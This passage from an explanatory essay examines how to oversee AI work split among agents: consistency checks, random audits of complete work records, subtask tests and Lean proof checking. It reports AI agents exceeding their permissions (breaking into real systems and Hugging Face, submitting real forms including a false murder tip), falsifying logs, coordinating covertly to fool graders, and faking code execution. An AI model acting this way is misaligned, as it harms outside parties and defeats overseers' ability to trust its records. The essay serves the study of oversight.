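The rates range so widely because the tasks differ. The X-ray checker was trained to make one narrow comparison. The story and finance studies used planted errors, so the number of errors to find is known, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Nobody knows how many contradictions Wikipedia or the Model Spec contains. The finance study counted a flag as right only if it also named the correct type of error, which lowers the scores, and it tested models that are now old.

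The story study seems to underestimate human performance. Its two writers each earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 stories within two days, which left little time for careful reading. A test of the agent built by Semnani and colleagues may offer a fairer comparison of people and tools. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found about 65% more inconsistencies per hour with the agent than with search engines and other tools of their own choosing.

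The agent flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, and people confirmed that 23 were contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopedia. This suggests that at least 3.3% of facts (±1.7 points) are contradicted, and the true share is probably higher because the agent misses some. On a harder set of facts, the agent gave a contradicted fact a higher suspicion score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its false alarms tended to come from missing context. It confused people who shared a name, treated rounded figures as conflicts, and compared statements about different years. It could also mistake "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" for a contradiction.

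Asking the checker for more proof can remove many false alarms. When Xie and colleagues asked a model to report conflicts within groups of related rules, it reported 221, of which 3 were real. They then required the model, for each conflict, to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text settles the matter. On the same groups of rules, it reported 13 conflicts, of which 5 were real.

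Giving the model the entire Model Spec at once produced 25 reports across two versions of the approach, and none was valid. Often the model had noticed a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Fukui's single readers did well with full documents, but Fukui's contradictions were deliberate and had no such exceptions.

Models also miss more contradictions as a text gets longer. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model look for contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000. This happened because the model could not list every contradiction in so long a text, not because the writing had improved. Wan and Chen now ask it to report only contradictions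 that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything earlier as evidence. He et al. found a similar decline in financial documents, where a score combining detection and precision fell from 40% to 17% as length rose from about 2,500 to 50,000 words.

### Pairs are too many and not enough

A task with n pieces has n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare. Ten pieces make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and the 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted from the Model Spec make 81,810. Comparing so many pairs is expensive and can produce many false alarms. Even the X-ray checker's false-flag rate of 0.6%, which looks excellent in a test where half the items are faulty, would produce nearly 500 false alarms if all 81,810 pairs were consistent.

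Checkers therefore have to choose what to compare. Xie and colleagues ignored conflicts between rules of different authority, because under the Model Spec the higher rule overrides the lower one. This removed about two-thirds of the pairs. They sorted the remaining rules by topic into 32 groups. Sorting by the document's own sections found only one of the five real conflicts, because the other four were between rules in different sections. Any grouping risks separating two pieces that conflict.

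A shared record can remove the need for many of the comparisons. The story-writing agent that Wan and Chen built keeps a record of each character's current state, past events that may matter later, and unresolved plot threads. It writes each chapter from this record and the outline, looking up earlier chapters only when it needs to, and then updates the record. For stories of 10,000 words, the results were mixed. With one model, the agent produced 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.2 for a version that used a running summary, but with another model the running summary did very slightly better. The record's advantage was clearer in longer stories. However, an error in the record will carry over into every later chapter that relies on it.

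Even checking every pair of sections would miss some contradictions. Suppose a project plan puts task A before B in one section, B before C in another, and C before A in a third. Any two of these claims can be true together, so the contradiction appears only when all three are compared. A program can catch this example by drawing an arrow for each "before" and looking for a loop, but claims in ordinary language rarely fit such a simple rule.

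*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the full set is not. The proof uses graph colouring, and it can be pictured as N people staying in N−1 rooms. For every two people, there is a claim that they are in different rooms. Any two of these claims can both be true, but they can't all be true because at least two people must share a room.

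Comparing claims in larger groups does not remove the difficulty. He and colleagues give a second example, which works like a row of switches. Each claim is that a switch is in the same position as the one before it or in the opposite position, and a last claim is that the final switch matches the first. If the number of "opposite" claims is odd, the claims cannot all be true, but leaving out any one of them makes the rest consistent. A checker therefore has to consider all of them at once to find the contradiction.

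Most real contradictions are probably much smaller than this, and He and colleagues offer a way to find them. A language model first judges whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the search splits the set in two. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the search holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other, and then does the reverse. It ends with a group of conflicting claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. If the model's judgements are always correct, the number of judgements needed grows with the size of that group times the logarithm of the total number of claims. But the method begins by judging the entire set, and language models do this less reliably as the set grows.

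The last step in their method deletes the fewest claims needed to remove every conflict. This keeps most of the material, but it can delete true claims and keep false ones. If three sections repeat a mistake and one section has the fact right, the smallest deletion removes the correct claim.

Every kind of consistency check can miss mistakes that the pieces share. In the subscription review, every section that relies on the incomplete finance workbook will give the same wrong total, so comparing the sections won't reveal the error. The checks can also miss omissions. If no section mentions renewal dates, the sections can't contradict each other about them. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding interface mismatches and contradictions, but not for finding inherited errors or requirements that nobody received.

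### When agreement guarantees a single whole

Theoretical computer science has an exact account of how much random comparisons can establish, from work on *probabilistically checkable proofs*. These are written so that a verifier can read a few randomly chosen places and still be likely to catch a false claim. Constructing such a proof usually means breaking it into many small pieces. The verifier then has to check whether the pieces come from the same proof, because each can look right on its own even if they don't. An *agreement test* compares overlapping pieces on the part they share. According to *Agreement testing theorems on layered set systems* (2019), the first such tests took polynomials that a prover had supplied separately for different lines or planes and compared them where those lines or planes intersect.

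In *Agreement tests on graphs and hypergraphs*, Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017) set out the simplest case, which Dinur and Steurer had proved earlier. Imagine n questions about a building, and a sheet of answers for every group of k questions. The sheets are supposed to be extracts from one master list, but that list may not exist. A tester draws two sheets that share exactly t questions and checks whether their answers to those questions match.

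If all overlapping sheets agree, one master list obviously fits them all. The theorem deals with sheets that agree most of the time. Suppose two randomly drawn sheets agree on all their shared questions with probability at least 1−ε. Then some master list matches all but a small fraction of the sheets, and it matches them exactly, on every question. That fraction is at most a constant times ε. The guarantee needs several conditions:

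- There is a sheet for every group of k questions, with its answers fixed before the tester draws.
- The total number of questions n is at least some constant multiple of k.
- The overlap t is at least a fixed fraction of k, and so is the part of each sheet outside the overlap.
- The tester draws uniformly from all pairs with that overlap.

The theorem is strong because the constant depends on the fractions in the third condition, but not on n or k. A simpler argument would allow the fraction of mismatched sheets to grow with k, so it would guarantee nothing for long sheets. Dinur and colleagues also show how to find a suitable master list, by taking the answer to each question that appears on the most sheets.

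An overseer can make a few random comparisons instead of checking an enormous number of pairs. If 300 random draws produce no disagreement, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of pairs disagree, however many sheets there are. But ordinary divided work doesn't meet the conditions. Ten sections of a report may have almost no facts in common, so the overseer would need several workers to answer the same questions. Covering every possible group of questions is infeasible for any sizeable task, and Dinur and colleagues note that very few other arrangements of pieces support theorems like this.

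The theorem also allows for a small fraction of pieces that do not fit. A proof can be designed to tolerate them, but a contract can fail because of one pair of clauses, and random draws would probably never compare those two.

The master list may also be false. If everyone who filled in the sheets worked from the same outdated plan of the building, the sheets will agree and, by the theorem, one list will fit them, but it will describe the building as it used to be.

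Agreement becomes more useful when somebody has also checked the pieces for some property. Dinur and colleagues give an example with networks. A network is bipartite if its points divide into two groups with links only between the groups. If every small piece passes a test for being bipartite, and the pieces agree with one another often enough, then a single large network fits most of them and is itself close to bipartite. Without agreement, the separate tests might have examined pieces of different networks. This works for properties that a test of small random samples can detect, and each piece still has to pass that test. If no subtask check compared the sheets with the actual building, agreement among the sheets cannot replace that comparison.

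## The case for reading a random sample of complete work records

A final reviewer who reads in the subscription review that a tool is dormant has no reason to doubt it. A consistency check can't compare the login count with anything unless another section also covers usage. But the work record of the worker who counted the logins contains the query that returned the service accounts and the step that dropped them.

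In a deep audit, an overseer reads complete work records because they are often the only place to see how a worker reached a result. The overseer chooses the records at random to estimate how many failures the other checks missed. A check's own results can't show this, because a missed failure looks exactly like a pass, and user complaints cover only the failures that somebody noticed. In a random sample of tasks that passed every other check, missed failures should appear about as often as they do in all the passed work, even if they are of a kind that nobody thought to look for.

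An agent can get the right answer through a flawed process, or follow the process well and still get the answer wrong. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a question about Formula 1. Agents had to find how many points the drivers older than 28 scored at the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The researchers wrote twelve yes-or-no questions about the process, such as whether the agent looked up the season's calendar and whether it used a program to add the points. An agent running on GPT-4.1 gave the right answer, 46, but did the sum without a program. One running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the process but got the answer wrong. A third, running on o3-mini, skipped the calendar, picked the wrong race and pretended to run the code, a pretence that nobody could detect from the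 final number alone.

### A deep audit, step by step

The organiser lists every finished task that passed the other checks, and a random number generator chooses among them. The people who ran the tasks should not know in advance which ones it will choose, or be able to swap a messy record for a tidy one. Gaps in the list are as damaging as a biased draw. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found this set in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained another incident, from January. A random sample from the same incomplete list would have missed that incident too.

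Next, the auditor reconstructs the task by collecting the user's original request, each worker's instructions, tools and permissions, and the files as they stood at the start. It helps to read what the worker did only after listing what a competent worker would have to do. Gritta and colleagues turn such a list into a checklist of factual questions and give more weight to steps that are risky to skip. They keep the questions as independent as they can, so that one early mistake doesn't make the agent fail every later question. The questions also have to allow for different routes to the answer.

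The auditor then reads every action, including each search, command, opened file and message, along with whatever reasoning the agent wrote between them. For decomposed work, this includes the helpers' records and everything they handed over. The text can be long; the GPT-4.1 agent accumulated more than 400,000 tokens on the Formula 1 question alone.

After reading the record, the auditor traces each important claim in the output back to its source. A monthly cost in the subscription review should lead to a contract, and a login count to a query. At each hand-over, the auditor compares what a worker found with what that worker passed on, which would reveal the missing service accounts. Tracing can also expose inherited errors, by leading back to the early mistake, and correlated support, by showing that several pieces of evidence come from the same source. It helps less with facts that never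 entered the record, such as the subscriptions that employees paid for with their own cards, although an auditor might notice that nobody asked about them.

Classifying a fault means recording what kind it is, where it began, which checks it passed, how much harm it did and what caused it, since the cause determines the remedy. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two AI models that submitted real forms against their instructions. The first was supposed to use a practice copy, but either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The second was told to stop before the final step, but expected one more confirmation page. Both are hidden process faults, but a better practice copy would fix only the first.

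An agent's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence of their cause. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had changed its view, after its researchers re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

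Finally, the overseer searches the remaining records for the same fault and adds a routine check for it. In the subscription review, this could be a rule that every usage count must list service accounts separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after its incidents. The classifier detects when a model aggressively probes the limits of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

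Replaying old records is a good way to test any new check. Anthropic replayed its incidents and found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### How many records to read

Let *f* be the share of tasks that contain a failure, *s* the auditor's detection rate and *k* the number of audits. An audit finds a failure only if the task contains one and the auditor notices it, which has probability *fs*. The chance that all *k* audits find nothing is (1 − *fs*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one find is

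1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*.

Setting this to 95% gives the number of audits an overseer needs.

| Share of tasks with a failure | Audits needed if the auditor notices every failure | Audits needed if the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of tasks, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Overseeing ten million tasks takes about as many audits as overseeing ten thousand, so sampling suits work done in large volumes.

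If all *k* audits come back clean, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate *f* is below 3/*k*, a result known as the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *f*)^*k* = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 10% after thirty clean audits and about 1% after three hundred. If the auditor notices only a fraction *s* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*ks*), so it doubles for an auditor who notices half of them.

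Audits that find failures can show how well the other checks work. Suppose those checks reject 400 of 10,000 tasks, all for real failures. Auditors read 300 of the 9,600 that passed and find three failures, or 1%. This suggests that about 96 failures got through, so the other checks caught 400 out of 496, or 81%. If the auditors notice only half of the failures in the records they read, about 192 got through and the figure drops to 68%. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only three failures. Even with perfect auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the other checks' detection rate runs from about 59% to 95%.

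So the overseer needs to estimate *s*, and can do so by slipping records with known faults into the auditors' pile. Known incidents can also serve, if there are enough of them. After Anthropic found the incident it had missed, it widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

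Reading a larger share of the risky work often makes sense. Suppose that in 600 of the 9,600 passed tasks the agent could change things outside the company. Auditors read 200 of these and 90 of the other 9,000, and find four failures among the risky tasks and one among the rest. Each risky task they read stands for 3 tasks, and each of the others stands for 100, so the estimate is 4 × 3 + 1 × 100 = 112 failures, or about 1.2%. Dividing the five failures by the 290 audits would give 1.7%, which is too high because risky tasks are overrepresented in the sample.

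The weighting works only if every task has some chance of being selected. It also makes the overall estimate less certain, since most of it now depends on a single detected failure. With one failure found in 90 ordinary tasks, the total among all the ordinary tasks could be anything from about 3 to more than 500. In exchange, the overseer gets a much better view of the tasks that could do the most damage.

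### Measuring failures and stopping them

A sample large enough to measure the failure rate will still leave most failures undetected. In the example with 96 missed failures, 300 audits would find about three, and the other 93 would go to users. If the auditors read the records after delivery, those three would reach users too.

A random sample may miss rare and serious failures entirely. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six test runs. If each run counts as one record, a random sample of 300 from the 141,000 would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance would have required reading more than 55,000 records. Where a single failure would be intolerable, the overseer needs a check that runs on every task, such as Anthropic's blocking classifier. Random audits can then estimate how often that check misses more common faults.

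An audit is better for informing decisions about the whole stream of work, such as whether to keep using an agent or where to add a check. It can also prevent failures indirectly, because finding one problem may lead reviewers to search for and find many similar cases, or to add a check that prevents future ones.

### When a shortcut stops paying

Random audits might also change how workers behave before anyone reads a record. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory that grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, treats cheating as a calculation. Suppose a shortcut gains a worker *G*, the overseer audits a share *a* of tasks, the auditor notices the shortcut with probability *s*, and getting caught costs the worker *P*. The shortcut stops paying when

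*a* × *s* × *P* > *G*.

If the auditor reads 3% of records and notices half of the shortcuts in them, the chance of catching any given shortcut is 1.5%, and the penalty has to be more than about 67 times the gain. If the auditor reads 10% of records and notices 80% of the shortcuts, the required penalty falls to 12.5 times the gain.

The worker must not be able to predict which tasks will be audited, or it could behave well on those and cheat on the rest. It must also believe that the audits will continue. An overseer who finds nothing for a year will be tempted to stop auditing to save money, and a worker who expects this is less deterred from cheating. The theory therefore favours committing openly to an audit rate and sticking to it.

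A contractor can lose pay or future work. An AI agent has neither, so it needs a different penalty, which in training can be a lower reward. A developer could audit a random share of practice tasks and deduct points for each shortcut found. If the expected deduction exceeds what the shortcut gains, training should favour honest work, even if the model doesn't know that audits exist. But training would also favour anything that lowers *s*, so the model might learn to take shortcuts that auditors don't notice.

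A penalty imposed after a task can't change what the agent did in it, so the prospect of an audit deters a trained model only if the model expects the audit and acts to avoid failing it. The companies that build and sell agents respond to ordinary penalties, so an overseer can also make their contract terms depend on audit results.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers some evidence that expecting an audit can deter agents from cheating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents taking a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible soon worked out how to produce the secret answers that counted as success. They held back from using them because they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not set up such a grader.

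It did not make the agents honest. They looked for ways to falsify their records and fool the grader, coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for clues about the grading. Some ran experiments to help the others even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. The threat of a failing score does little to deter agents like that. These agents are an extreme case, since many had no honest way to succeed and most ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. But an overseer who relies on deterrence should expect agents to shift some of their effort from cheating to concealment.

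### What reading the records has found

Several groups have read agents' records on a large scale. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. Both kinds of run can be scored as successes if only the final answer is checked.

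Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests turned up more serious conduct. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic began reading the test records on 23 July, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incident it found at that time dated from April. In August it found one more, which was seven months old.

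In October Anthropic published a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one belonging to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description", although Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the record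 as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable. The discovery came nineteen days after Anthropic had published the results of its search through 481 million records. That search either did not cover the tip or did not treat it as serious. People have to decide what a search will look for, and this one looked for break-ins, starting from signs of internet access. An auditor reading the record for any fault would probably have noticed a made-up witness statement, but only if the random sample had included that record.

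Most of this evidence comes from searches, and much of it from searches that followed an incident.

| Review | What it covered | How it selected records |
|---|---|---|
| Gritta and colleagues | 20 research questions, three agents | The first 15 questions of a public benchmark and 5 new ones |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 benchmark runs | Search with the help of a language model |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 141,000 records, later 481 million | Search, begun after the OpenAI incident |
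| Anthropic, October 2026 | Tests and internal use | Examples the company had observed |
| METR, August 2026 | About 1,300 records from the OpenAI incident | Keyword search, after the incident |
| Samples within METR's investigation | 100 messages and 30 records | Random |

None of these reviews drew a random sample from ordinary work, so they don't show how common such faults are. They do show that complete records contain serious faults that earlier checks had missed, sometimes for months. METR's two random samples had narrower purposes. In one, 9 of 30 agents had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The estimate is 30%, but with so few records the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

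The METR investigation also shows how the reading can go wrong. Three investigators had six days, and many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR says a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

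Gritta and colleagues had far better results from AI readers. GPT-4.1's answers to their checklist questions agreed with those of human readers 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. But it judged only 20 tasks, and it is much easier to tell whether an agent opened a calendar than to work out what a thousand agents were trying to do. An overseer might reasonably have a model answer the checklist questions and leave the open-ended reading to people.

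Even a careful reader depends on the record being accurate. About 7% of the records in the OpenAI case contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified, so the log showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones, and its AI analysts missed some of the falsification it already knew about. A deep audit therefore needs a log that the agent cannot alter and a way to compare that log with traces the agent left elsewhere. METR made such a comparison by picking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the records for the actions that had posted them. It concluded that its records included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that most of the records were missing a small part of what the agent had done.

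## The case for better subtask checks and no added layer

Final reviews, consistency checks and deep audits all look for faults that workers have already made. An overseer could instead spend that money preventing the faults. If the instructions for the pieces together guarantee the goal, and every piece meets its instructions, then the whole meets the goal and nobody needs to review it.

Extra checking may also achieve more when it is applied to the pieces rather than the whole. Suppose a product has 100 pieces, and each still has a 1% chance of a fault after its subtask check. If the faults are independent, 63% of products will contain at least one. A final reviewer who catches six out of ten faulty products would reduce the share that get through with a fault to 25%. A second subtask check that catches nine out of ten of the remaining faults would reduce it to below 10%.

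These detection rates are only an illustration, but checking one small piece does have advantages. The piece is short enough to read closely, and the worker can fix a fault before later work inherits it. An overseer can also measure how reliable a small step is by running it thousands of times, whereas few organisations have thousands of finished products to learn from. And a slightly better subtask check would be enough to catch some failures of the whole, such as the invitation to dance that a model mistook for a marriage proposal.

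### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves the disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had almost always failed with more than about six disks.

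MAKER treats each move as a separate subtask. A new call to a language model receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. The system discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format. It keeps requesting responses until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, and passes that answer to the next step.

Let *p* be the chance that one response is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong responses agree. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The mirror image is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely. The vote therefore selects the right answer with probability

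1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The whole task succeeds only if the vote at every step succeeds, so the chance of an error-free run of *s* steps is the chance that a single vote succeeds, raised to the power *s*.

If *p* is 99%, a model working without votes makes its first error after about 100 steps on average and has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of six.

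If each response costs *c*, the expected cost of the run is about

*csk* / (2*p* − 1).

In the example with a lead of four, that is about 4.3 million responses, or just over four per move. Discarding bad responses raises the total. If only a share *v* of all responses survives, the total has to be divided by *v*.

Voting becomes very expensive when subtasks are larger. With *m* moves in each subtask, the cost is also divided by *p*^(*m*−1). For subtasks of 1,000 moves, a lead of three would be enough, but the run would cost about 17,000 times as much as with single moves. An attempt gets all 1,000 moves right only about once in 23,000 tries, so the system would spend nearly all its money on attempts that don't match.

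In the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. They first ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. Discarding odd responses also helped to keep errors independent. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short responses but about one in ten for those over about 700 tokens. When a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

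The researchers supplied most of the task's structure in advance. They decided what counted as one step, and every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. A worker needs no record of earlier moves beyond the previous move and the current positions of the disks. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact matching. Meyerson and colleagues chose this set-up to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one.

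If the strategy had been wrong, the voters would have agreed on wrong moves. Voting also lowers accuracy on any step where the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of choosing correctly to about 16%. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues also had models propose how to split the problem and other models vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but arithmetic has well-known ways of splitting a problem that are certain to work.

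### Writing the tests along with the plan

Most tasks come without a ready-made strategy, so someone has to decide how to divide the task and how to check the parts. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give both jobs to one planner, a strong language model that is given the whole task. For each subtask, the planner writes instructions and a set of acceptance tests. Some tests are short programs, which might check that an output is a list of positive numbers. Others are instructions for a model that judges the output's meaning. The planner also specifies the name and format of everything one subtask passes to another.

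Cheaper models then do the subtasks without seeing the original request. If an output fails any of its tests, the model receives the reason and tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total. If the third attempt also fails, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan.

Xu and colleagues compared this system with three alternatives on five sets of problems. GPT-4.1 did the planning and GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks.

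| Method | Questions across several articles | Basic programming | Hard programming | School maths | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4.1 agent, no split | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Split, no subtask checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Split, general subtask checks | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| Split, tests written by the planner | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

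On every set, splitting the work without checking it did worse than using one strong agent. General checks, in which a model compared each output with its instructions, recovered much of that loss. Tests written by the planner did best on every set, and beat general checks by about 12 percentage points on the two hardest. On hard programming, letting the planner write a new plan raised the score from 31.1% to 40.5% with these tests but made no difference with general checks, probably because a specific test failure gives the planner more information about what to change.

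The advantage over the single agent was only 0.4 points on olympiad problems, and it did not hold for every planner. With Claude Sonnet 4, one agent answered 84.4% of the questions across several articles. Splitting the work without checks lowered this to 74.2%, and adding the planner's tests lowered it to 64.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already good at a task, writing a good plan can be harder than solving the problem. Requiring an output to pass every test may also do harm. If seven tests each independently reject good work 5% of the time, at least one will reject it about 30% of the time.

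A planner that sees the whole task can build some knowledge of the goal into each subtask check, for instance by requiring a renewal date for every software contract. But a planner that overlooks renewal dates will leave them out of both the instructions and the checks, so the checks won't reveal that the task was split wrongly.

### Proofs that have to fit together

Computer-checked mathematics largely avoids this problem, because the checker tests whether the pieces fit together as well as whether each one is correct. One worker can prove theorem B on the assumption that theorem A is true, while another worker proves A. The proof checker Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that accepts the combined proof only if A, exactly as stated, supplies what the proof of B needs. The check fails if the two workers used different definitions, and if nobody has proved A, it remains visible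 as an unproved assumption.

The company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete proof of about 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

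The original proof was also decomposed work, since different people wrote and reviewed its articles. Translating it into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small ones. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how they gave the agents an initial blueprint of the argument and had to find a way around this step. Unlike MAKER, which could not have detected a mistake in the strategy it received, Lean exposed one in the argument that Axiom set out to follow.

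The first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, was built in a similar way. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform behind it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

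### What people still have to read

Lean can show that a proof establishes a statement as written in code, but people still have to check that the code matches what they meant. Mistakes are easy to make. For whole numbers from zero upwards, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that includes a subtraction may not mean what it would on paper. In the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem would be trivially true if one family of groups were defined loosely enough to include every group.

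Such gaps occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many cases the written and Lean versions differ in subtle or significant ways. OpenAI's Lean-checked result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is also disputed. OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of the pure theory, which is part of a famous prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the checked theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which is not enough on its own according to the official problem description. Both sides can accept that the code is correct and still disagree about whether it proves what OpenAI announced.

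Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what people should test before they trust AI-written proofs. Eight days later the Riemann hypothesis provided an example, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records how volunteers applied the four criteria within about a day:

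- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last two criteria matter most when the writer of a proof might cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. A dishonest writer could change the statement slightly or add a convenient assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. One of the comparison tools guarantees that the statement is the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel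 accepts it, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. The kernel can also have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

Even the best example of correctness by construction includes a small final review, in which people check that the statement and its definitions match what they wanted to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was quick because experts had done it in advance. The classification of finite simple groups requires more reading because its statement depends on definitions of many families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

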